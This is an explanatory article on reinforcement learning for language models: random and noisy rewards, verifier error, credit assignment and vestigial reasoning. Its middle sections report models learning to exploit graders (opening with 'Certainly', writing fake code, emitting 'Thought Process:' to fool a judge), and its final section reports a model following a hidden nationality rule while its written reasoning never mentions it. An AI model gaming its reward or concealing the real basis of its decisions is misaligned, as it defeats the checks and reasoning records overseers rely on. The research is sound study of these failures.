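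Mao and colleagues varied the prompts more finely. They took OLMo-2 from the end of mid-training, when it scored 20.5% on their arithmetic test, and trained it on coin flips with five kinds of prompt. Four kinds kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, and differed only in what stood in place of the question. The fifth consisted entirely of random tokens. The test always used real maths questions:

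| Training prompt | Runs | Best final score | Average final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, maths question | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction, maths question in shuffled order | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction, question on another subject | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction, random tokens | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
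| Random tokens only | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

A model can apparently get much better at arithmetic without training on any arithmetic questions, as long as the prompt tells it to do maths. But the average score fell in three of the four conditions with that instruction. The runs with real maths questions had the lowest average of all, and almost half of them collapsed.

The instruction most clearly affects how far scores move. With random tokens and the instruction, 16 of 32 runs changed by more than 10 points, up or down, compared with none without the instruction. Four runs with the instruction had large gains and none without it did, but that difference could be chance. The model's trained weights changed by a similar amount in both conditions, so training on random tokens alone may mostly have changed parts of the model that matter little for arithmetic.

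Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. It started at about 44%, and its final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction but only from 43% to 51% without it. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "solve", which the other random prompts could contain.

### Three stages of a model's development

If the starting model matters this much, its response to random rewards might tell us something that its test score does not. Mao and colleagues define reachability as the highest average score that any permitted training method could achieve from a given starting model within a fixed budget. Training on coin flips is one such method, so its average score is a lower bound on reachability.

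They tested 37 versions of OLMo-2, from early pre-training to the end of mid-training, with 500 steps of training on arithmetic problems. Each version had four runs with correct rewards and eight with coin flips. They describe three stages:

| Stage | Tokens seen so far | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
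| Receptive | 3,896 billion | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 3,901 billion | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

A dormant model does not improve with either correct or coin-flip rewards, a receptive model improves only with correct rewards, and an autodidactic model can improve with either. The difference between dormant and receptive models is well supported and goes beyond their starting test scores. For example, two versions of a model, trained on 462 and 839 billion tokens, both started at 3.5%, but after training with correct rewards the first averaged 5% and the second 31%.

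The order was similar for OLMo-3-7B, although large gains from coin flips came later in its mid-training. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B became receptive but never autodidactic. Timing also depends on the task. After 462 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 could learn to look up facts in a prompt with 97% accuracy, long before it could learn arithmetic.

But mid-training adds more than general ability. OLMo-2's mid-training text included many school maths problems like those in the test. The model had not seen the test problems themselves, but it may have learned the method for solving them, and the coin flips may then have made it use that method more often.

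Mao and colleagues argue that rewarding a model by coin flip is a fair test of what it already has, because the rewards cannot teach it which answers are right. In their proof, two training runs have the same starting model and the same random draws but different answer keys. Both models write the same first response and get the same coin flip, so they receive the same update and write the same second response. This repeats until training ends, so the answer key has no effect on the result, even if it marks every right answer wrong.

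The average update can still be nonzero, because a training rule can push a model in some direction without using an answer key. The proof also covers only the training itself. An experimenter who picks the best of eight runs has to use the key, and the choice can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about it. Even one bit is enough to choose a model that gets everything right over one that gets everything wrong.

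### The best run and the average run

Mao and colleagues define reachability by the average run, but they highlight the best run in several of their main charts. The best run can look impressive even if training has no average effect. Suppose chance alone scattered the final scores around the starting score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best run would typically finish nearly 30 points above the starting score with 8 runs, and about 40 points above with 32.

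The best score for the version from the end of mid-training depended heavily on the number of runs. After 8 runs on ordinary maths questions, the best score was 23.5%. After 32 runs it was 78%, while the average had stayed at about 14%. Only 3 of the 32 runs gained more than 10 points. At that rate, 8 runs have a 54% chance of producing at least one such gain. If an experimenter tested two identical models with 8 runs each, there would be about an even chance that only one would seem to benefit from coin flips.

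On average, the autodidactic stage raised scores less than in the table of stages, which shows the version with the largest gain. Across the 12 mid-training versions, the average change from coin flips ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Over all 96 runs, the average gain was 3.7 points, with a typical error of about 3.5, so the true average could well be zero. Forty runs ended above their starting score and 55 below it. The average gain came entirely from the 15 runs that ended at 50% or more, while the other 81 lost 5.7 points on average.

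Chance also explains many of the differences between versions. Runs from the same version typically differed from their average by about 23 points, so an average of eight runs has a typical error of about 8 points. The 12 averages had a standard deviation of about 12 points, which suggests some real differences, but the error is large enough that ranking the versions by their averages is risky.

None of the 200 coin-flip runs from pre-training versions ended at 50% or above, compared with 15 of the 96 from mid-training. If both groups had the same underlying rate of about 5%, 0 in 200 would be extremely unlikely, so chance alone does not explain the difference. Mid-training seems to make very high scores possible under random rewards, even if the average run hardly benefits.

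Those high scores depend on lenient scoring, though. The instruction asked for the final answer on a separate line after a marker, but the main scoring program also accepted correct numbers elsewhere. When the marked line was required, all 15 runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero.

Many of the gains were also temporary. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 scored at least 50% in one of the tests held every 100 steps, but only 15 did so at the end. In the experiment with different prompts, one run trained on questions about other subjects reached 86% at step 300 and finished at 22.5%, two points above its starting score.

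## Graders that are right only some of the time

A verifier that makes mistakes can still teach a model, as long as right answers earn rewards more often than wrong ones. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the probability that the verifier rewards a right answer, and FPR, the false positive rate, the probability that it rewards a wrong one. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds the average for a wrong one by

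J = TPR − FPR.

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the contingency between a right answer and a reward. It was 0.60 for the earlier verifier that is right 80% of the time.

J sets the direction of the average update. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability c. Under the plain policy gradient, a right answer raises the preference for answering correctly by α(1 − c) times the reward, and a wrong answer lowers it by αc times the reward. The average change is

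c · α(1 − c) · TPR − (1 − c) · αc · FPR = α · c(1 − c) · J.

If half of 100 answers are right, a verifier with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2 rewards, on average, 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Its J, which is TPR minus FPR, is 0.7. Randomly flipping 40% of a perfect verifier's rewards lowers J to 0.2, with an average of 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones rewarded. At 50%, the averages are 25 and 25, J is 0, and the reward no longer depends on whether an answer is right. A small positive J leaves the direction of learning intact, but the learner needs more samples to find it.

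If the verifier rewards 25 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, J is −0.1. Wrong answers are then more likely to be rewarded than right ones, so they become more common as training continues. In the extreme case J is −1, as when Wu and colleagues rewarded only wrong answers to their arithmetic problems and the model collapsed.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is then J/σ. Since σ is positive, the division changes the size of the step but not its direction. Here are the gaps for large groups:

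| TPR | FPR | J | J/σ when the model is right 50% of the time | J/σ when it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

When the model is nearly always right, a perfect verifier gives almost every response the same reward, so σ is small and dividing by it enlarges the step. If 40% of the verdicts are flipped, the rewards stay as mixed as before and the step is not enlarged. The noisy learner therefore starts at 20% of the clean learner's speed and falls to 9% of it (or about 15% in groups of eight).

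### Where learning turns into collapse

In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy on a problem that the language model can sometimes solve, and any negative J leads to zero accuracy. Noise that doesn't change the sign of J affects only how long this takes, but the delay can be considerable. If the verifier never rejects right answers, the error rate eventually shrinks like 1/t², so a tenfold reduction takes about three times as many steps. If it sometimes rejects right answers, the error rate shrinks like 1/t, and the same reduction takes ten times as many.

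The prediction of perfect accuracy also assumes that training does not penalize the model for moving away from its original version. With such a penalty, the model stops improving once the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a noisier verifier makes its final accuracy lower, however long it trains.

They tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs for each kind of noise. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems. After 1,410 steps, the scores were:

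| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning reverses where the theory predicts, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the formula suggests, since a signal three times as strong in the other direction added only two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing models may have written responses that exceeded the length limit. The training software gave these a reward of zero, which would have pushed J down further. The runs were also too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

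The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory of late training, but that theory predicts the opposite, because errors should shrink faster when the verifier rejects no right answers. A better explanation is that the model was still at an early stage. When most programs are wrong, a verifier that accepts no wrong programs gives few rewards, and dividing by σ makes each one count for more. In groups of eight, for a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the average gap in advantage is about 0.75 with only false rejections and 0.60 with only false acceptances. Once the model solves nearly everything, the gap is larger with only false acceptances.

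### How much noise do language models tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used PPO to train models on 57,000 maths problems. They chose 40% of the problems at random and flipped the reward for every response to them, so wrong answers were rewarded and right ones were not. The correct rewards on the other 60% outweighed the flipped ones.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that such robustness claims are mistaken. They rechecked the answer key that Shao and colleagues had filled with a model's supposedly wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of those answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and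 Kang removed these problems and trained again with GRPO. They also used 600 examples, 62% of which contained human errors, to train five larger models to write database queries, and compared the results with those from training on corrected examples.

| Study | Model and test | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions flipped | 72.0%, against 75.9% with clean rewards |
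| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 50% of questions flipped | Training failed |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 30% of questions flipped | Fell to 0% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests | 10% wrong answers in the key | 1.5 points below clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 100% wrong answers in the key | 9.0 points below clean training |
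| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, several maths tests | Random numbers as the key | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, database queries | Human errors in 62% of examples | 5.7 to 12.1 points below clean training |

Shao and colleagues found a gap of only 5 points between the correct and incorrect keys, so removing the accidental right answers seems to have widened the gap to 9. But the two sides disagree less about partial noise than the later paper's title suggests. With half of the key wrong, Zhu and Kang's models lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500, close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues' models lost with 40% flips.

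The high scores reported by Lv and colleagues are also weaker evidence about the noisy verifier than they seem. They are peak scores, and Qwen2.5-7B started at 5%, far below what it can do with a suitable prompt. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 stock phrases such as "we know that". The model still reached 70.2% before its performance declined, so much of the rise from 5% evidently did not require checking the answers.

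J does not explain every result in the table. With 30% flips J is 0.4, so Llama should have learned slowly, but its score fell to zero. Lv and colleagues attribute this to its weaker reasoning. An answer key containing only wrong answers never rewards a right answer and sometimes rewards a wrong one, so J is negative and the model should have collapsed, but it did about as well as a model rewarded just for putting its answer in the box. Good formatting helps on every question, while a wrong answer to one question is probably of little use on the next. However, when given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training.

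The harm from grading errors also depends on how they fall within a group of responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping the grades of 10% of single responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by at most 2. This contradicts Lv and colleagues, who expected flips of single responses to do little harm.

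Dividing by the standard deviation could produce this difference. If all eight responses to a question are right, flipping every reward leaves the rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. Flipping just one reward gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. At a 10% flip rate per response, 57% of such groups contain at least one flip.

### Correcting the reward

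If the verifier's error rates are known, a simple formula can make its rewards right on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, developed this approach before its use with language models, adapting it from work on mislabelled data. For a reward of 0 or 1, the correction is

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J.

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A right answer now earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, just as with a perfect verifier. For rewards with more than two levels, Wang, Liu and Li use a table that gives the probability of observing each reward for each true reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the table to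 continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

The correction restores the average reward but adds no information. With 40% flips, the two rewards become +3 and −2, so they are five times as far apart as before, and individual updates are wrong just as often. With 50% flips, the formula divides by zero. But if J is negative and known, the correction reverses the rewards and the model can learn the right answers.

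GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant FPR/J, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor 1/J. If J is positive, a correction applied before these steps therefore has no effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies its correction afterwards. One of its two methods needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers, which it estimates by sending about a tenth of the rejected responses to a second, small verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, this method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats, but the gains with real verifiers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

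Zhu and Kang gave this correction method the true error rates, and it still failed to make up for wrong answer keys. The method applies the same error rates to every question. When half of the answer key is wrong, the verifier is accurate on half of the questions and misleading on the rest, and a correction based on the average does not distinguish between them.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

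A grader's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on anything else about the question or the response. A model may learn to cause systematic errors, although it cannot learn to cause random ones.

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and begins 1% of its responses with "Certainly". A grader accepts every response that begins with this word and judges all others correctly. Its FPR is only 0.01, so J is 0.99, which is almost perfect. However, responses that begin with "Certainly" are always rewarded, while other responses are rewarded 30% of the time. The contingency between the word and the reward is therefore 0.70, and the model learns to say the word. Once it always does, the grader accepts everything, so FPR is 1, J is 0, and the reward no longer favours correct responses.

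In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with decimals, using graders that were right only some of the time. In the results that Gupta and Joshi quote, accuracy reached 85.6% with an accurate grader, levelled off at 64.3% with one that always accepted "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% with one that always accepted "python".

A model that opened with "Certainly!" went on to do the sum in the usual way, but one that used "python" wrote code it could not run and then made up the output. The damage came from this change of method, not from the word itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had often reached right answers on MATH-500 by writing code this way, but here the habit replaced a method that worked. Egashira and colleagues predict the damage from how often the trigger appears at the start and how large an advantage it brings. When a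 trigger worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it.

Another grader accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled. A version that treated answers that were too high differently from answers that were too low could cause a collapse, even though it made fewer mistakes at the start than the symmetrical version. A grader's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will go.

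Graders did less harm when they wrongly rejected right answers. When the grader rejected a common way of writing formulas, the models stopped using it and then learned almost normally. The models could also switch to Chinese when the grader rejected answers in English.

Real graders make both kinds of mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. J is therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. The judge's errors may also be easier to exploit. After one policy was trained against a judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

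Not every systematic error leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Training did not make such programs more common in any of three model families, which is what the theory predicts when J is positive. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated on a few tasks, so the average concealed them.

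Repairing a grader can help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which retraining a judge on outputs it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances, though a new search found other such outputs that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating the faulty grader with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader every 10 steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps.

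Engineers may not notice the problem from the training data, because the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the data available during training generally cannot reveal which accepted answers are wrong. If the grader accepts every response that begins with "Certainly", its record looks the same whether those responses are right or not. The paper proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the reward. In its experiments, this reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of right answers.

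## Delayed rewards and steps that had no part in earning them

Even with a perfect verifier, a learner can reinforce the wrong actions if the only reward comes at the end of a long sequence. The reward does not show which action earned it, so the simplest learners reinforce every action in the sequence.

Suppose the button program now makes 20 presses per episode, with a separate pair of preferences for each press. Pressing left on the first step earns a point, which arrives after the last press. The other 19 presses don't affect the reward. All the probabilities start at 50%, the step size is 0.5, and the learner subtracts a baseline of 0.5.

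If the program presses left first, the point arrives, and the probability of each of its 20 presses rises from 50% to 56%. If it presses right first, no point arrives, and each probability falls to 44%. Either way, the chance of pressing left on the first step rises to 56%, because making right less likely makes left more likely. On any other step, the program is as likely to strengthen left as right, so the average change is zero. But within a single episode, the probabilities on those 19 steps change by as much as the probability on the first, even though the later presses don't affect whether the point arrives.

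The difference appears only over many episodes. With a step size of 0.05, the chance of pressing left on the first step reaches about 87% after 100 episodes. By then, the chance on a typical useless step has drifted about 6 percentage points from 50%, and the one that has drifted furthest of the 19 is usually around 63% or 37%. The problem is worse for a neural network than for this program, because all the network's steps share the same weights, so the random pushes on useless steps also disturb the useful one.

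In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) call this way of assigning credit "post hoc ergo propter hoc", the fallacy of assuming that one event caused whatever followed it.

### Credit by recency

An older approach gives more credit to recent actions. The learner attaches a number, called an eligibility trace, to each action. The trace starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor at every later step. When an unexpected reward arrives, the learner credits each action in proportion to its trace.

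With a factor of 0.9, the last of the 20 presses has a trace of 1 when the point arrives, while the first has a trace of 0.9¹⁹ = 0.14. The first press, which earned the point, gets 1.5% of the credit, compared with 5% if all the presses shared it equally. If the last press had earned the point, it would have got 11%.

Eligibility traces thus give more credit to actions closer in time to the reward, much as Skinner thought food reinforced whatever an animal had just done. This works well when actions usually have quick effects, but *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) points out that closeness in time is only a heuristic. In one of its test problems, the first decision matters most even though it is furthest from the outcome.

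*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a task much like the 20 presses. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end. Any other start earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. If a learner multiplied the final reward by 0.9 for each of the 18 steps of delay, the 150 points would count as 22.5, and the best start would look like a loss of 27.5 points.

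The trace methods in the paper's comparison also revise their predictions from one step to the next, so they can eventually find the best start. But the paper proves that methods that do this need exponentially more updates to correct their predictions as the delay grows.

### Why the apples hide the key

A long delay does the most harm when other rewards arrive in the meantime. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues studied this in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), using a task called key-to-door. In the first room, an agent can pick up a key, which earns nothing. It then collects apples worth five points each. In the last room, it can open a door to collect another reward, but only if it has the key.

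The apples arrive after the key, so a learner that credits each action with all later rewards credits the pickup with the apples too. Picking up the key has no effect on them, so this extra credit averages out, but it varies a lot. Hung and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio of signal to noise in the update for the first room, which is roughly

(average update)² / (C × variance of the apple rewards + variance without apples),

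where C does not depend on the rewards. If the apples dominate the noise, doubling their variance halves the ratio. The learner can compensate by averaging over twice as many episodes.

Mesnard and colleagues made a harder version in which the door gives 1 point and each of ten apples gives either 1 or 10, with all apples in an episode having the same value. An agent that collects all the apples gets 10 or 100 points from them. If both values are equally likely, the standard deviation of that total is 45 points, while the key is worth 1 point. By the earlier formula for comparing two noisy actions, the learner would need about 32,000 episodes with the key and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. If every apple always gave 1 point, a skilled agent would get the same 10 points each time, and a few episodes would be enough.

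Another experiment by Hung and colleagues separates the effect of the apples' reward from the effect of the delay. The agent had to look for a coloured square, collect apples for 30 seconds, and then choose the matching colour. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with a searchable memory learned to look for the square, provided they gave distant rewards nearly full weight. When the apples were worth five points each, none of the ordinary agents learned to look for it.

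Giving less weight to distant rewards reduces the noise from the apples but also shrinks the final reward. At 15 steps a second, a 30-second delay is 450 steps. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the final reward counts for about 1% of its value when the agent decides whether to look for the square.

### Moving the reward to an earlier step

Hung and colleagues' solution, temporal value transport, uses the agent's memory. To predict its reward at the door, the agent learns to look up whether it picked up the key. When the agent retrieves an old memory strongly enough, the algorithm adds the agent's current value prediction to the reward at the remembered moment. The pickup then appears to earn an immediate reward, with no apples in between.

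In the main key-to-door experiment, only the agent with value transport learned to pick up the key reliably. In the first room, the return it learned from had nearly a hundred times less variance than the ordinary return. But the agent still had to pick up the key by chance a few times before it had anything useful to remember.

Value transport can also create false credit, because it rewards whatever the agent recalls, whether or not it helped. Hung and colleagues tested value transport on tasks that did not require assigning credit over long delays. The agent mostly did about as well with it as without it, and slightly worse on one task.

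RUDDER instead trains a network to predict the final return after every step, and rewards each step with the change in that prediction. In the 20-press example, an accurate network would predict 0.5 before the first press. After a left press it would predict 1 and keep predicting 1, so the first press would get +0.5 and the other 19 would get nothing. A correction at the end makes up the difference between these rewards and the real return, so the total reward for the episode doesn't change. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore doesn't change either. In the example, the correction would be 0.5 whichever button the program pressed first, so it would favour neither.

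*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler alternative that spreads the return evenly over all the steps. Here it would give every press 0.05 points after a success. The learner would get its rewards sooner, but would still need many episodes to find out which press mattered.

RUDDER was exponentially faster than the trace methods on the 20-move task. Its advantage was less clear on 52 Atari video games, where it learned faster than a version of PPO on 32 and finished with higher scores on 29. If two equally good methods split 52 games by chance, one or the other would win at least 29 about half the time. The gains were larger on four games, including Bowling, that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards, since any mistaken change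 in the prediction adds a reward or penalty to the step where it occurs.

### Crediting only the actions that made a difference

Hindsight credit assignment takes the probability of each action given the later outcome and divides it by the action's ordinary probability under the policy. In the 20-press example, the program pressed left first in every successful episode, although it normally does so only half the time, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. For a useless press, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

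The learner multiplies later rewards by this ratio to estimate each action's value. The average reward is 0.5, so pressing left first is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. Pressing right first never occurs in a successful episode, so its ratio and value are both 0. On every other step, both buttons are worth 0.5, so neither gains an advantage. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the probability of success after the action divided by the overall probability of success. The ratio is therefore 1 exactly when the contingency is zero, however soon the reward follows the action.

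These figures assume that the learner knows the ratios. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the learner usually has to estimate them, and that a poor estimate can give credit to a useless action. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the learner can train a network to predict which action the learner took, given the states before and after that action.

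Mesnard and colleagues use hindsight to improve the baseline instead. In their example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. If Alice credits her own play for the win, she will reinforce her mistakes. An ordinary baseline doesn't prevent this, because she didn't know how good Megan was before the match. She knows afterwards, and because her own play didn't affect Megan's skill, she can fairly include that skill in the baseline. A win was nearly certain with Megan on the team, so Alice's advantage is close to zero.

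In the harder key-to-door task, the apples' value corresponds to Megan's skill. Suppose the agent picks up the key half of the time and always opens the door when it can. With 10-point apples, the return is 101 with the key and 100 without it. An ordinary baseline of 55.5 gives advantages of 45.5 and 44.5, so both choices look very good. A baseline that accounts for the apples' value is 100.5, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5.

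This is much like subtracting an exogenous reward, except that the learner has to discover in hindsight what to subtract. Mesnard and colleagues train one network to extract, from the whole episode, information that helps predict the return. A second network predicts the agent's action from that information, and the first is penalised when this prediction improves. If the information is independent of the action, the method leaves the average update unchanged and never increases the variance of the advantage.

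If the information reveals the action, the baseline can predict the whole return, and every advantage becomes zero. The agent then attributes everything to chance and stops learning, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. They saw a milder form in a simple choice task with very little noise, where their method did worse than the plain policy gradient because it attributed some of the agent's own effect to luck.

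The method solved the harder key-to-door task quickly and consistently. An ordinary learner with a baseline needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. When the apples' rewards varied little, both the method and the ordinary learner solved the task, while two versions of hindsight credit assignment struggled. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that those versions relied too heavily on imperfect estimates of the hindsight probabilities.

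Researchers still use simplified versions of the task. In *Look Back* (2026), the plain policy gradient with a group baseline (RLOO) reached 82.0%. Replacing some of the real attempts in each group with imagined ones from a learned model of the environment raised this to 93.6%, averaged over five runs.

### Credit for the steps of a language-model agent

A language-model agent may search the web, run a program and read the output before it answers. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual GRPO training, which gives each whole attempt one reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that if an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at the third turn, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

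Several recent methods compare individual steps instead. If two attempts pass through the same state and then take different actions, the learner can compare their results from that point on. But those results also depend on later actions and luck. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore give a comparison more weight when the action explains more of the variation in results. If the real differences between actions in a state have a variance of 1 and later events add a variance of 3, the comparison gets a weight of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. *AdaStep* reports consistent improvements with three models on three sets of tasks, including simulated shopping and household chores.

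*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps. It estimates how critical a step was from how unlikely the response was under the model's own probabilities. This adds almost no computation, but an unlikely response is not necessarily important. On two of the same sets of tasks, the paper reports the highest average success rates among the methods it compared.

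Not every task brings an agent back to the same state. The method in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) doesn't need repeated states. It predicts eventual success from each point in an attempt, much as RUDDER predicts the return, and relies less on predictions that seem unreliable. Other methods use a language model to get information about a step. The one in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) measures how likely a fixed model considers the correct answer to be after each turn. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the model reviews its own steps once it knows the outcome.

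An agent can succeed more often and still perform useless steps, so a higher success rate doesn't show that these methods credit the right steps. *From Outcomes to Steps* offers more direct evidence because it also reports that its method ranks actions more accurately.

### Reasoning that may have outlived its use

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and rewarding a right answer reinforces that text whether or not it contributed to the answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of this text is left over from earlier training and no longer helps the model.

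The post's main evidence comes from a loan-approval experiment in *Do models say what they learn?*, another 2025 LessWrong post. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess invented applicants. The model had to write its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. A hidden rule rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

After training, the model followed the rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but never gave nationality as a reason. It described a $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for a Canadian applicant and as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American applicant.

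At the request of the first post's author, one of the researchers then made the trained model answer without writing any reasoning. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt, and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The author concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and blamed the lower accuracy on the unfamiliar format.

Guessing would score about 50%, so without the text the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. In another test, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality and changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, but left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, which suggests that most of them followed the text rather than the new nationality.

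Both results make sense if the model can either use the nationality in the prompt directly or write a favourable or unfavourable assessment based on it and follow that. In normal use, both routes lead to the same recommendation. One commenter called the text a convenient cache for a decision the model had already made, and expected the text to matter less with longer training. In a follow-up test, only about 37% of recommendations stayed the same when the researchers kept just the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest.

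If training did reach the point where the answer no longer depended on the text, the average reward would be the same with or without a given sentence. The average push on that sentence would then be zero, as the earlier derivation shows, so training would have no steady tendency to remove it. Neuringer's pigeons similarly kept pecking after their food no longer depended on it, although accidental rewards may have helped maintain the pecking.

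Random drift could still remove a useless sentence, but it is more likely to preserve a common one. If a model writes the sentence 90% of the time, drift under the plain policy gradient with small steps has about a 74% chance of raising that rate to 99% before lowering it to 1%. Under GRPO, even drift nearly stops once the model is almost always right. At 99.5% accuracy, 96% of groups of eight responses contain no wrong answers, so if all the responses in those groups are also formatted correctly, their advantages are all zero.

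The loan experiment also seems to have included a small penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty would have favoured the old style of reasoning even if that style didn't affect the answers, so the style's survival is not clear evidence for the zero-push argument.

A commenter objected that useless reasoning would mostly disappear if training included a strong penalty for length. Even a weak penalty can have a large effect under GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight responses in a group are right, and four of them contain a useless sentence that lowers their reward by 0.01 points. The four with the sentence get an advantage of −1, and the other four get +1.

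The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but advised against it because the model might learn to hide more of its reasoning in fewer words. The author also thought vestigial text could be a useful, though unreliable, record of how the model used to reason, as fossils are useful to biologists.

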